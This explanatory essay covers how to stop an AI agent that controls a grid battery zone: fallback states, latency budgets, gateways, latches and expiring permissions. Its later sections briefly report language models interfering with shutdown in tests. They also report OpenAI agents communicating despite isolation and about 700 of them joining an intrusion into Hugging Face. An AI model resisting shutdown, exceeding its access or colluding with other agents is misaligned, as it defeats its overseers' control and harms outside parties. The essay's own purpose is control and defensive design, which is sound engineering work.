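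If the batteries are charging, disconnecting them raises the frequency instead. The connection rules for generators in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/631* (2016) require them to start reducing output at a threshold between 50.2 and 50.5 Hz. Owners have to justify an initial delay of more than two seconds. On the small grid, a surplus of 300 MW would raise the frequency by 3 Hz in two seconds if nothing else reacted, so a generator could meet the rule and still respond too late.

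### How disconnections deepened the Iberian blackout

A disconnection can pass the frequency test and still be dangerous, because the formula leaves out voltage. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. A 49-member panel described a combination of causes and no single root cause in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (March 2026), published by ENTSO-E, the European grid operators' association. None of the causes the panel listed involves an AI agent.

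Much of the explanation concers reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering net energy but strongly affects voltage. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in a constant ratio to the real power they produced. When one of these plants reduced its output or tripped, it absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage and caused more plants to trip.

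At 12:32 that day, large renewable plants began to cut their output by a total of about 500 MW, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW in five provinces just after. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid, and two seconds later its alternating-current lines to France disconnected.

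Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was meant for low frequency and could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. It may have made the cascade worse. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* reports the Spanish government's view that disconnecting consumers further reduced the load on the lines. Lightly loaded lines absorb less reactive power, so their voltage tends to rise.

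The first trip, of 355 MW, was only slightly larger than the battery zone's output and equal to 1.4 percent of Spain's demand, which Digital Substation reports as 25,638 MW. With 100 GW·s of stored energy, the formula predicts an initial fall in frequency of less than 0.09 Hz per second, which seems harmless. The panel's simulations also indicated that more rotating mass would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the rest of Europe.

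A trip of that size would not ordinarily black out a country. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, but generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, which left almost no margin. Some plants tripped earlier than the rules allowed. Operators switched Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

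The battery zone could contribute to a similar cascade. If its inverters, which convert the batteries' direct current, run at a fixed power factor of 0.98 and absorb reactive power, they absorb about 61 megavars at 300 MW. Opening the breakers ends this absorption immediately, and ramping the output to zero ends it over two and a half minutes. If the inverters control voltage directly instead, as the panel recommends for generators, they can keep absorbing reactive power while delivering no real power. The fallback state therefore has to specify reactive power as well as real power.

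### Ramping to zero

Ramping the batteries down to zero output over 150 seconds uses only 6.25 MWh, and they can then stay at zero indefinitely with most of their charge intact. Ramping to zero is a good fallback if other plants have 300 MW in reserve, and the best one if the agent was making the batteries produce too much power. It fails if the reserves are already in use.

Grid companies already use a graduated version of the stop command. National Grid's *NGED Active Network Management Guidance* (2023) describes how the British company limits generators and large consumers that could overload its local networks. A control panel at each site enforces the limits in stages. The site has 30 seconds to comply with a new limit. If it doesn't, the panel signals it to drop to a preset value, by default 0 MW, usually within another 30 seconds. If the site still doesn't comply, the panel opens the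 breaker.

The panel sends the limit as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes, where 12 means zero power. If a fault on this connection drops the current to 0 milliamperes, which is not a valid limit, the site should reduce its power to zero. If the panel loses contact with the control centre, it waits for a set time and then orders the preset value.

Zero is a reasonable default for these generators because the scheme exists to keep them from overloading nearby lines. The same default could be harmful in a zone that is supplying power during a shortage. The timing wouldn't suit the battery zone either, since bringing 300 MW to zero in 30 seconds means 10 MW per second, five times that zone's limit.

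National Grid's scheme also automatically lifts the order to reduce power once communications return, although staff have to reset a breaker that has opened. This is safe for a site that follows fixed instructions, but an agent that has been stopped must not regain its authority just because communications return.

### Holding the last output

Holding the output avoids a sudden change in power at the stop, but the zone can sustain that output for the full half-hour only if all its sites run out at the same time. A site with half the average charge will be empty after 15 minutes at 1.5 MW, and the zone's output will start to fall then.

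The effect of a hold also depends on whether the batteries hold their last setpoint or their measured output at the moment of the stop. Suppose the operator stops the agent just after it has ordered the zone to go from 300 to 400 MW. If the batteries hold the setpoint, their output will keep climbing for another 50 seconds, and the agent's last order will take effect after the stop. If they hold the measured output, they will stay at 300 MW.

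A held value can become wrong within seconds if the grid changes. During the Iberian collapse, the direct-current link to France was set to deliver constant power. Power Magazine reports that the link kept exporting until 12:33:24, when the peninsula was already severely short of generation.

The value may also have been wrong from the start, and such an error can go unnoticed for a long time. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) describes a similar problem, although it involved frozen measurements instead of setpoints and no AI. On 9 January 2019, a telecommunications line between an Austrian and a German substation failed, and measurements from four cross-border lines stopped reaching TenneT's German control centre. The equipment sent a new value only when the flow changed, so the missing updates looked like steady flows.

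TenneT's control system was supposed to compare a main measurement with a backup, but it was using a single incoming value for both, so the frozen figures passed the check. The controller's estimate of the German imbalance was off by as much as 1,000 MW, and the frequency across Continental Europe drifted slightly low.

Operators noticed the drift the next morning. TenneT checked its figures that afternoon and again late in the evening, and they appeared normal. It found the fault at 09:37 on 11 January, 44 hours after the line had failed. Before then, the drift had coincided with a routine evening dip, and the frequency had fallen to 49.808 Hz. The French operator's system had automatically cut about 1.7 GW of industrial demand. Almost all the primary reserve was in use then, so the grid could not have absorbed another large loss without affecting consumers.

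A held battery output that was moderately wrong could do similar damage unnoticed, because other plants would compensate and nobody would see an alarm until something else failed. The controller that holds the value should therefore record when the measurement was made, compare the measurement with a meter the agent cannot influence, and reject anything too old or too far from the approved schedule. According to a later ENTSO-E report, European grid operators have since adopted similar measures, including comparisons of data between control systems and best practice for detecting frozen values. These checks can't show whether the operator pressed stop because 300 MW was the wrong amount to begin with. For that case, the operator needs a separate command that changes the output after the agent has lost control.

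### Returning to an approved schedule

A schedule that a person approved before the problem began has an advantage over the last setpoint, which the faulty agent chose just before the stop. It also fits the plans of the grid operator and other companies. But someone other than the agent must have written the schedule, or at least checked it. Otherwise the stop only replaces the agent's latest plan with an older one.

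The main weakness is that the batteries may no longer be able to follow the schedule. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-driven robots, points out that a failure can leave a robot in a state where it cannot continue its original plan. The same can happen to a battery. If the schedule calls for 200 MW over the next hour but the agent has left the zone's batteries with only 150 MWh, they would run out after 45 minutes.

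Before switching to the schedule, a simple program can check whether the remaining charge is enough and shorten or scale down the plan if it isn't. The change from 300 to 200 MW should also stay within the ramp limit, so it takes 50 seconds. After that, the schedule stays usable until the charge runs out, the approved period ends, or grid conditions differ too much from the forecast it was based on.

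### Following local frequency and voltage rules

Each inverter can measure frequency and voltage at its own terminals and respond without communications. Its response to frequency usually follows a droop setting, which determines how much the power changes for a given deviation. The European code for generators allows a droop of 2 to 12 percent. With a droop of 5 percent and a threshold of 50.2 Hz, a zone rated at 400 MW would cut its output by 80 MW if the frequency reached 50.7 Hz.

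The droop rule raises or lowers the output from some starting level, so it has to be combined with another fallback that sets that level. It also needs to take priority over that fallback. Under the European code, the response to high frequency prevails over any other setpoint for real power. The code as adopted in 2016 does not apply to batteries, but its order of priority is worth copying. If the frequency rises while the zone is holding 300 MW, the droop rule should reduce the output. Loss-of-mains protection should rank above both, so that a battery holding its output does not keep an isolated part of the network energized.

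Equipment can follow local rules for hours, since doing so uses little energy unless the deviation is large or lasts a long time. The rules keep a disturbance from growing, but they don't return the frequency to 50 Hz. An inverter also cannot detect that a line 20 kilometres away is overloaded.

A badly chosen rule can also cause harm, as the fixed power factor did in Spain. Many inverters responding quickly to the same signal can set off an oscillation. In the half hour before the Iberian blackout, voltages and power flows oscillated 0.63 times a second. Power Magazine reports that the expert panel traced the oscillation to power converters in southern Spain.

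### Passing control to conventional software

The most capable fallback is an ordinary program that takes one target for the whole zone and divides it among the 200 sites according to their charge. The operator or the grid's existing automatic generation control can supply the target. With regular attention, this arrangement can run as long as the batteries have energy or can recharge.

The fallback has to be a different program from the fast routine that turns the agent's plans into setpoints. If the two share code or measurements, the fault that prompted the stop may also affect the fallback. Conventional software can be wrong too. In 2019, a conventional controller accepted frozen measurements for 44 hours.

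When the program takes over from the agent, it should start from the zone's measured output and move away from it gradually. If it calculates its first target from scratch, the zone's output may jump by tens of megawatts. Engineers can keep the program running in the background, with its outputs blocked, while the agent is in charge. This keeps its information current and lets them notice if it has stopped working.

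### Combining the fallbacks in the battery zone

No single fallback suits the whole period after a stop. The zone could instead go through a fixed sequence stored at each site, so that it still works if communications fail:

| Time after the stop | Total output | Energy left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 minutes | Hold the measured 300 MW | 125 MWh |
| 5 to 35 minutes | Fall by 10 MW per minute | 50 MWh |
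| After 35 minutes | 0 MW, still connected | 50 MWh for responding to frequency |

Local frequency and voltage rules take priority throughout. The ramp is twelve times slower than the permitted maximum, which gives the grid operator half an hour to start or buy replacement power. The 50 MWh left at the end could support an 80 MW response for more than half an hour. These figures assume that the sites share the work according to their charge, so each site must have stored its share before communications fail.

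The operator can leave the sequence at any point by handing the zone to conventional software. If the output was the problem, the operator can skip the hold and ramp down at 2 MW per second. If the grid is already short of power, the operator could extend the hold, but each extra minute uses 5 MWh. The five-minute hold does not extend the separate time limit for stopping the agent's commands.

If the batteries are charging when the operator presses stop, the same sequence happens with power flowing in the opposite direction. The sites fill up instead of emptying, so the length of the hold depends on how much more energy they can store.

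### Stopping several zones at once

If ten such zones run the same agent and its supplier discovers a dangerous fault, the operator will want to stop all ten immediately. Together they are supplying 3,000 MW, about the loss that Continental Europe's primary reserve is sized to cover. Disconnecting them all from a grid with 100 GW·s of stored kinetic energy would make the frequency start falling at 0.75 Hz per second, ten times the rate for one zone. Ramping them down together at full speed would remove 1,200 MW a minute. If they all held their output until they were empty, the 3,000 MW would disappear after about half an hour, when the operator may believe that the emergency is over.

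Ending the agents' authority is separate from changing the output, so the operator can remove control from all ten agents at once while the zones hold their output, then release the zones one by one. At 150 seconds per zone, the release takes 25 minutes and never removes more than 2 MW per second. The last zone holds 300 MW for 22.5 minutes before its ramp begins and still has about 31 MWh when the ramp ends. Releasing the zones with the least charge first leaves more margin, and the operator can check voltages and line flows after each zone before releasing the next one.

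A communications failure is harder to manage because the sites then have to act without instructions. Networks' *Dealing with a digitalised grid if the internet breaks down* discusses thousands of home energy systems that lose contact with the network company, and mentions disconnection as one possible response. If every home disconnected after the same delay, the simultaneous disconnection would itself cause a sudden change in power, which a random delay avoids. If each of the 200 battery sites waited a random time of up to ten minutes before shutting down, the zone would lose an average of 0.5 MW per second. The sites also need a random delay when communications return, or they will all resume together.

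## Setting the time limit for a stop

The battery zone's fallback sequence starts only after the agent has lost its authority. Until then, a faulty agent can move the zone's output by another 2 MW every second, so the time a stop takes determines the size of the disturbance to the grid. Engineers can calculate the longest tolerable delay from the largest tolerable disturbance, but first they need to know how long each step of the stop takes.

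### Seven parts of the response time

Seven things happen between the agent's first wrong setpoint and the operator's certainty that the agent has lost control:

| Part | Ends when | Counts as stop latency? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The operator sees that something is wrong | No |
| Deciding | The operator chooses to stop the agent | No |
| Acting | The operator presses the control | No |
| Transmission | The stop command reaches the command gateway | Yes |
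| Blocking | No further agent command can take effect | Yes |
| Equipment response | The batteries are in their fallback state | No |
| Confirmation | The operator sees proof that the agent has lost control | No |

When the gateway closes, setpoints that passed through it a moment earlier may still be travelling to the batteries. Blocking is complete only when the last of them has arrived or become too old for the batteries to accept.

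Equipment response is not part of stop latency because the agent has already lost control, but it adds to the harm if battery power keeps moving in the wrong direction. A late confirmation does no harm by itself, but an operator who sees no confirmation may assume that the stop has failed and open the breakers, and the grid would then lose 300 MW.

A supplier that advertises an "immediate" stop may be counting only the milliseconds between when the gateway receives the command and when it rejects the next setpoint, leaving out the half a minute the command could have spent in a queue beforehand. A useful claim has a start point, an end point and a worst case. For the battery zone, it could read: "No setpoint from the agent can take effect at any battery later than 2 seconds after the operator's first press, even on a congested network with one failed link." Time spent on any confirmation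 screens after the first press counts towards the 2 seconds.

### Milliseconds inside a substation

The shortest limits apply inside substations. IEC 61850, the international standard for communication between substation devices, sorts messages into classes by how long they may take. *Latency-Neutral Passive Cyber Monitoring for Grid-Edge Operational Technology Networks* (Byrne, Abukhousa and colleagues, 2026) gives limits of 20 milliseconds for fast automatic interactions, 10 milliseconds for status changes and 3 milliseconds for safety trips. *Evaluation of Time-Critical Communications for IEC 61850-Substation Network Architecture* (2015) gives a limit of 4 milliseconds for high-performance protective relays.

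An operator's stop command does not necessarily travel as fast as a protection relay's message. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry for the standard lists protection messages separately from operator messages and from commands with access control. According to *IEC-61850 Performance Evaluation in a 5G Cellular Network* (2022), remote-control commands can travel as MMS messages, which are meant for exchanges where delay is not critical. MMS uses the internet protocol TCP, which resends lost data, so one lost packet can delay the command. A supplier that quotes 3 milliseconds for an operator's stop is probably quoting the requirement for a relay.

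Ordinary messages can still be quick on a good network. Byrne and colleagues measured how long a control computer in their laboratory waited for readings from a power meter. Over an hour and about 31,000 MMS requests, the average round trip took 5.5 milliseconds and 95 percent took 7.6 milliseconds or less, but the slowest took 110 milliseconds. The researchers traced the slowest replies to the control computer, whose processor had reduced its own speed, so checking only the network would have missed the cause. The test used a single network switch and only read values, so its averages are weak evidence of how long messages would take on a real grid.

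### Seconds between the control room and the site

Over longer distances, a central computer often polls each site, which means it collects readings at fixed intervals. AESO's *SCADA Technical and Operating Requirements* (2023), guidance from the grid operator in Alberta, Canada, gives intervals of 2, 7 or 15 seconds, depending on how old the data is allowed to be. NERC's *Balancing Authority Control* sets a maximum interval of six seconds for the data used to calculate area control error, a measure of how far an area is from its planned balance.

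These figures describe incoming data, so they affect noticing and confirmation but not stop latency. If the battery zone's output starts to fall just after a poll, the operator's screen shows the old value until the next one. At 2 MW per second, output can change by 4 MW during a 2-second interval and by 30 MW during a 15-second interval. NERC warns that operators who question their data act later. Routing information through a cloud service adds delay. In Byrne and colleagues' laboratory, security alerts took an average of 3.4 seconds to reach the cloud, about 600 times as long as a typical meter reading took.

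Under AESO's rules for wind and solar plants, when AESO sends a plant an output limit, the plant's controller sends back the limit it is using. The same kind of confirmation would suit a stop command, with the command gateway reporting whose setpoints it is accepting. The operator still needs to know what to assume when no report arrives. AESO requires data to be available 98 percent of the time, which allows about a week of missing data a year. Outages with an accepted repair plan don't count towards this.

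Outgoing commands can also follow a fixed cycle, such as the four-second cycle of Ontario's automatic generation control. A stop command that had to wait for the next cycle could leave the control room up to four seconds late, so it should go out as soon as the operator presses the control.

The agent's cycle also determines how many more setpoints it can send before it stops. A stop latency of 2 seconds leaves time for at most one more round to the 200 sites, while 35 seconds leaves time for eight or nine rounds, or up to 1,800 setpoints.

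### What a small site must do when a command arrives

IEEE 1547-2018, a standard for generators and batteries on local distribution networks, requires each site to have a setting called "permit service". When an outside command disables this setting, the site must stop supplying power within 2 seconds. This requirement overrides the site's voltage and frequency functions.

Disabling the setting disconnects the equipment quickly, but it doesn't stop the agent. Disabling it at all 200 sites would take 300 MW off the grid within 2 seconds of the command's arrival. If the agent can write to the same setting, it could then turn the sites back on. The breakers may also stay closed. NRECA's *Guide to the IEEE 1547-2018 Standard and Its Impacts on Cooperatives* (2019), written for rural electricity companies in the US, explains that an inverter can meet the requirement by blocking the power electronically.

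IEEE allows more time for the gentler changes that a fallback state needs. A site has at least 30 seconds to reduce its output to a new limit. It has up to 30 seconds to start changing its control mode, and the change itself takes between 5 seconds and 5 minutes. Switching the batteries from the agent's setpoints to local rules could therefore take more than five minutes even if every site complied. An owner who needs a faster change has to require it in the equipment contract.

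The limits on mode changes run from the moment the command reaches the site's own interface. Narang and Ingram (2019) point out in *Highlights of IEEE Standard 1547-2018* that the network carrying the command is outside the standard's scope. A site could therefore meet every requirement even if the command took a minute to arrive. They also note that a site may take up to 30 seconds to answer a request for data, so confirmation can be slow even when the stop is fast.

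Commands sent to small sites over public networks may have no useful upper limit on delay. Germany controls many small sites through smart-meter gateways. Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* that an attacker could in theory delay a valid command by up to about 48 hours. They assumed that ordinary delays were zero, so the figure describes how old a command the system might accept, not how long commands normally take.

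Even if the stop command arrives on time, a setpoint the agent sent earlier could reach a site hours later and still take effect if the site accepts old commands. Sites can prevent this by rejecting any setpoint that is too old when it arrives. If the stop command reaches the gateway within 1 second and the sites reject setpoints more than 1 second old, the stop latency cannot exceed 2 seconds, however long the network delays a setpoint. This limit depends on accurate clocks, because a site whose clock runs 1 second behind would accept a setpoint that was 2 seconds old.

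### Average delays and emergencies

AESO calculates total delay by adding the delays of each segment of the communication path. The same method works for a stop path if engineers add the worst-case delays instead of the averages. For example, if a path has five segments and each is independently late for 1 message in 100, about 5 in 100 stop commands will be late on at least one segment.

In an emergency, the delays are unlikely to be independent, because the disturbance that makes the operator press stop may also set off thousands of alarms and cut power to communication equipment. An average measured over a quiet month is therefore a poor guide to how long an emergency stop will take.

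Urgent messages can also get stuck behind routine ones. The engineering website Electrical Engineering Portal describes a simulated substation network in which the average delay of urgent messages stayed within the permitted 3 to 4 milliseconds. The delay still rose sharply at times because devices sent messages repeatedly and switches forwarded them in order of arrival. The simulation's designers concluded that networks need to give time-critical messages priority. The same queueing could cause much longer delays on a slow link to a remote site. If 10 megabytes of alarms are waiting on a link that carries 1 megabit per second, a stop command at the back of the queue waits 80 seconds, during which the zone's output can change by 160 MW.

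Sending the stop separately to many sites makes a strict time limit harder to meet. If each of the 200 sites has a 99 percent chance of receiving the command within 2 seconds, the chance that all of them do is 13 percent. But on average only two sites will be late, and together they produce about 3 MW. A single block at the command gateway avoids most of this problem. Where the stop must reach every site, the specification could limit the late sites' total output, for example to 10 MW after 2 seconds.

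### Calculating the limit from the harm

How far a faulty agent can move the zone's output (the excursion) depends on how fast the output changes and for how long:

excursion = rate of change × total time

The total time runs from the first wrong movement until the output stops moving. If the operator needs 60 seconds to notice the problem, decide and press the control, and the stop path takes another 35 seconds, a figure taken from OpenAI's limit for a stop, the output can move by 190 MW at 2 MW per second. An agent that is wrongly reducing the output would take it from 300 to 110 MW. If the agent is raising it instead, the output rises by only 100 MW, because the batteries reach their combined rating of 400 MW after 50 seconds.

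The table compares this case with four alternatives, all for falling output:

| Arrangement | Rate (MW per second) | Total time | Excursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with a 35-second stop path | 2 | 95 seconds | 190 MW |
| Operator with a 2-second stop path | 2 | 62 seconds | 124 MW |
| The same, but the batteries keep moving for 30 seconds after the stop | 2 | 92 seconds | 184 MW |
| Operator with a 35-second stop path and a lower rate limit | 1 | 95 seconds | 95 MW |
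| Automatic limit at 50 MW | 2 | 25 seconds | 50 MW |

Shortening the stop path from 35 to 2 seconds reduces the excursion by about a third, because the operator still takes 60 seconds. Halving the permitted rate of change reduces it more, even with the 35-second path. A fast stop path achieves little if the batteries are still moving towards a distant setpoint and take 30 seconds to change mode.

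To set the time limit, engineers divide the largest power deviation the grid can tolerate by the rate at which the deviation grows. At 2 MW per second, if other plants can make up for 150 MW, the limit is 75 seconds. The operator takes 60 seconds, which leaves 15 for the stop path and the batteries' response. If other plants can make up for only 100 MW, the limit is 50 seconds, and no stop path is fast enough because the operator alone takes 60.

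The 60 seconds are an assumption, and the true figure depends partly on how the agent fails. If its output drifts by 0.1 MW per second, the operator may not notice for a long time. An alarm that compares the output with the approved schedule makes the calculation less sensitive to this:

excursion = alarm threshold + rate of change × time after the alarm

If the alarm is set at 20 MW, a slow drift takes 200 seconds to trigger it. If the operator then takes 50 seconds to respond and the stop path takes 2 seconds, the excursion reaches only about 25 MW. At the full 2 MW per second, the alarm sounds after 10 seconds and the excursion reaches 124 MW, as before. Fast failures therefore determine the time limit, as long as the alarm works and uses measurements that the agent cannot alter.

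The disturbance continues after the output stops moving. After an excursion of 124 MW, the batteries need another 62 seconds to return to 300 MW at the permitted rate. A nearby line that can carry an overload for one minute may therefore trip even though the operator met the time limit. In that case, the limit has to be based on the overload the line can tolerate.

If stopping the agent requires a phone call to the battery owner, the human time is even longer. Each extra minute allows another 120 MW of change until the batteries reach their own limit.

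### Rate limits and automatic trips

When the calculation leaves too little time for a person, something else has to limit the damage until the operator can act. A rate limit does this by slowing every failure. The gateway or the inverters should enforce it, because a limit inside the agent's software may fail along with the agent. The limit also makes the battery zone less useful. At 1 MW per second, the zone needs 100 seconds to add its last 100 MW when another plant fails, twice as long as before.

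An automatic limit ends the agent's authority when the output moves too far from the approved schedule. In the fast failure, a 50 MW limit acts after 25 seconds. This assumes the device detects the excursion and blocks the agent instantly. If it measures the output every 4 seconds and takes another 2 seconds to block the agent, the excursion can grow to 62 MW. A grid that cannot tolerate more than 50 MW therefore needs a threshold of 38 MW or a faster device.

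The automatic limit should trigger the same fallback state as the operator's stop command. Tripping the batteries instead would turn a 50 MW excursion into the loss of the zone's entire remaining output.

Automatic limits can also act when they shouldn't. If a power station fails and the agent correctly raises the batteries' output by 80 MW, a fixed limit of 50 MW would stop the agent just when the grid needed the extra power. Engineers can reduce this risk by allowing larger changes in the direction that supports the grid, for example by raising the upper limit when the frequency is low.

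IEEE 1547 shows a similar trade-off. According to NRECA, the 2003 edition required small generators to stop supplying power within 0.16 seconds if the voltage fell below half its normal level or rose more than 20 percent above it. Small generators were rare then. As their numbers grew, simultaneous trips began to threaten the wider grid, so the 2018 edition allows longer trip times and requires generators to stay connected through some disturbances.

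The largest safe setting also depends on how many zones could fail together. If ten zones run the same faulty agent, their combined output can change by 20 MW per second. A human stop after 62 seconds allows a change of 1,240 MW, and a separate 50 MW limit in each zone allows 500 MW. If the grid can tolerate a change of only 150 MW, a limit shared across the zones has to act within 7.5 seconds.

Operators are still needed for failures that stay within the automatic limits. An agent that follows its schedule to within 40 MW may still overload a local line or drain the batteries before the evening peak. These problems develop over minutes or hours, and recognising them may require information that a simple limit doesn't use. Gao and colleagues similarly argue that a robot's useful response time depends on the physical process, so slow planning can coexist with fast correction if the two are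 consistent. In the battery zone, the automatic device and the operator should therefore work from the same approved schedule. Otherwise the device may stop an agent that is following the operator's latest plan.

### Actions that no later stop can undo

The excursion formula works for changes that build up gradually. But an agent that can open breakers can remove 300 MW in one step, before the operator has noticed anything, so a faster stop path would not prevent this.

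Reversing such an action can take much longer than carrying it out. Under the default settings in IEEE 1547-2018, a site that has tripped must wait at least 300 seconds after voltage and frequency return to normal, and then raise its output gradually. A 2 MW battery that was supplying 1.5 MW would need almost nine minutes to return to that level. If the agent tripped the whole zone by mistake, the grid would lose about 34 MWh in that time, even if the operator stopped the agent a second later. Some harm is permanent, for example if the agent cuts off power to a customer who depends on medical equipment.

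Stopping an agent partway through a series of actions can itself cause a problem. Zhang and colleagues warn that a switching plan may break operating limits before it reaches a safe arrangement. For example, if an agent plans to open one line and then close another, and the operator stops it between the two steps, the remaining lines may be overloaded until someone closes the second line. A program outside the agent should therefore check every intermediate state before allowing the first step, and reject any plan that would be dangerous if stopped partway.

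The simplest protection against single actions that are hard to reverse is to give the agent no access to them. The battery agent needs to send setpoints but does not need to open breakers. If an agent needs such an action, the gateway can hold the command until a person approves it.

The gateway could also announce the action and carry it out after a delay unless the operator objects. If the operator needs 60 seconds and the stop path takes 2, a 90-second delay leaves a margin of 28 seconds. But the action still goes ahead if the operator misses the announcement, so requiring approval is safer when the grid can wait. When it can't, such as when the frequency is collapsing and customers must be disconnected within seconds, a protection relay should make the decision.

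## Building a stop path that does not depend on the agent

The stop path has to work even if the battery agent ignores the command or acts against it. A stop message sent to the agent works only if its software is running, receives the message, interprets it correctly and acts on it. An operator who has lost confidence in the agent can't count on any of these, because the program may have frozen or an attacker may control it. In tests, some language models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down. The operator can still notify the agent, but no part of the stop should wait for its reply.

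### From the operator's control to the command gateway

In the battery zone, the operator's control could be a physical button on the desk in each control room. A small current flows through the button while the agent has permission to act. Pressing the button interrupts the current, as does a broken wire or a dead power supply, so this part of the path is fail-safe. A button on a screen is cheaper, but it relies on a workstation that may be slow or frozen in an emergency, so it is better as a second control than as the only one.

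The channel from the button to the command gateway should share as little infrastructure as possible with the agent, including servers, network switches, power supplies and cloud accounts. Two cables in the same duct count as one channel if a digger could cut both at once. The agent also should not be able to change the channel's settings. If it can change firewall rules, for example, it could accidentally block the stop command while fixing a different network problem.

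The stop command takes effect at the gateway, where it blocks everything the agent sends. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar layer between an AI agent and a robot. The layer checks each action against a set of rules, monitors the action as it runs, and lets a person override it. In 1,000 randomized simulation trials, it intercepted 96.2 percent of unauthorized actions. When conditions changed during an action and made it unsafe, the robot continued in 22.2 percent of cases, compared with 100 percent without the layer.

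These figures would be too low for a stop command, but the gateway's task is easier after a stop, when it only has to reject every setpoint from the agent. In normal operation it has to judge whether each setpoint is acceptable, and it will sometimes be wrong. Engineers can build the post-stop rejection as a separate and much simpler function, placed after the rule checks, so that an error in the rules cannot let a command through.

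The gateway can't stop an agent that can go around it. Battery manufacturers often provide their own web portals and maintenance connections, and an agent with a password for one of these could keep changing setpoints after the stop. Each site should therefore accept setpoints only from the gateway. This also lets the site block other commands before anyone has identified the program sending them. Similarly, according to Perez, the AI company Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 before it knew where the intrusion came from.

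The stop also has to revoke the permissions the agent already holds. Many systems issue a token that remains valid for an hour or more, so closing the agent's account may leave it with a working token. If the gateway checks the agent's current permission for every setpoint, an old token has no effect.

### Cancelling queues and stopping sub-agents

When the gateway closes, some commands may still be in its queue and others may already be at the sites. If a site accepts schedules in advance, a schedule the agent uploaded at noon can still control the battery at three o'clock. The fallback state has to replace such schedules as well as the current setpoint. Labelling every stored instruction with its author lets the site delete the agent's instructions and keep those a person approved.

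The gateway should discard the commands it blocks. The battery agent issues 3,000 setpoints a minute, so if the gateway stored them during a 20-minute stop, it would have 60,000 outdated setpoints ready to release when someone restored the agent's permission. Software that automatically resends failed commands can cause the same problem, so engineers have to turn this feature off or give each command an expiry time.

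An agent may also have started other agents to do part of its work. Perez warns that stopping activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. About 1,200 agents took part in the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Anyone stopping such a group from a list of known agents could easily miss some.

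In the battery zone, permission to send commands could belong to the zone instead of to individual agents. Revoking that shared permission would then end every sub-agent's authority at once, including any sub-agents the operator didn't know about. Technicians could later find and close the programs still running.

The zone's gateway can block only commands to equipment in the zone. A sub-agent that sells energy on a market or sends instructions to another company uses a different connection. Each of those connections needs its own block, which the same button can trigger.

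### Starting the fallback, confirming the stop and preventing a restart

The gateway should block the agent before starting the fallback. If it starts the fallback first, the agent's next setpoint could cancel it within 4 seconds. The sites also need to be able to start the fallback themselves in case the gateway's message doesn't reach them. For example, each site could start it after 12 seconds without a valid setpoint, which is three of the agent's rounds.

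The operator then needs evidence that the stop has worked. The sites can provide an independent check by reporting who sent the last setpoint they accepted, and when. The operator's screen could show that no site has accepted an agent setpoint since 03:12:07, and that 198 of the 200 sites are in the fallback state. The gateway's own report is weaker evidence, because a faulty gateway could report that it was blocking commands while letting them through. The zone's output can't confirm the stop, because the first stage of the fallback holds it at 300 MW, and an agent still in control might hold it there too.

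A latch keeps the agent blocked until a person resets it. The latch has to survive a power cut, so the gateway should always start up in the blocked state. Resetting the latch should only permit a restart, and starting the agent should take a separate action. Likewise, under IEC 60204-1, releasing a machine's emergency stop button must not set the machine in motion.

### A stop signal or a permission that expires

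There are two basic ways to tell the gateway to block the agent. In the first, the gateway lets the agent act until it receives a stop signal. In the second, the gateway lets the agent act only while it keeps receiving fresh permission, and each permission expires after a short time. The second method works like the dead man's control on a train, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go.

| Situation | Stop signal | Expiring permission |
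|---|---|---|
| Link works and the operator presses stop | Gateway blocks the agent when the signal arrives | Gateway blocks the agent when the last permission expires |
| Link has failed and the operator presses stop | Agent keeps control | Agent has already lost control or soon will |
| Link has failed and nobody wants a stop | Agent keeps control | Agent loses control needlessly |
| Control room equipment freezes | Agent keeps control and the operator can't stop it | Agent loses control when renewals end |
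| Attacker cuts the link | Attacker prevents a stop | Attacker causes a stop |

For the battery zone, the expiring permission is safer as long as the fallback state is sound, since a needless stop then does little harm. Its disadvantage is how often it causes needless stops. Suppose each permission lasts 2 seconds, the control room renews it every 0.6 seconds, and the network loses 1 renewal in 100 at random. Three renewals should arrive before a permission expires, so the agent stops needlessly only if all three are lost. The chance of that is one in a million each time, but with about 53 million renewals a year, it would happen roughly once a week.

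Renewing the permission every 0.3 seconds gives six chances to renew it before it expires, instead of three. Random losses would then cause a needless stop about once in 10,000 years, but real networks don't lose messages at random. A switch that takes 3 seconds to restart loses every renewal sent during that time. The permission would have to last longer than the outage to avoid a stop, but a longer permission also leaves a faulty agent in control for longer when the link fails.

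Combining a stop signal with an expiring permission avoids most of this conflict. The gateway blocks the agent as soon as it receives a stop signal, and the permission expires if no signal can get through. The permission could then last 5 seconds without slowing an ordinary stop, but if the link failed, a stop could take longer than the 2-second limit in the zone's specification. Engineers who want to keep that limit have to accept more needless stops or build a better link.

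A permission renewal sent just before the stop signal may reach the gateway just after it. To keep the gateway from treating that renewal as a new permission, the latch must block all renewals until someone resets it. The latch must also engage when a permission expires, because the gateway cannot detect whether the operator pressed the stop button while the link was down.

The other precaution is to have the program send a renewal only while it detects current flowing through the button. An ordinary program that sends renewals on a timer may keep sending them after the button's wiring has failed, and the permission then never expires.

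### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI announced a working system of this kind on 9 November 2026. It stops AI models that run experiments and evaluations on the company's research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks these jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

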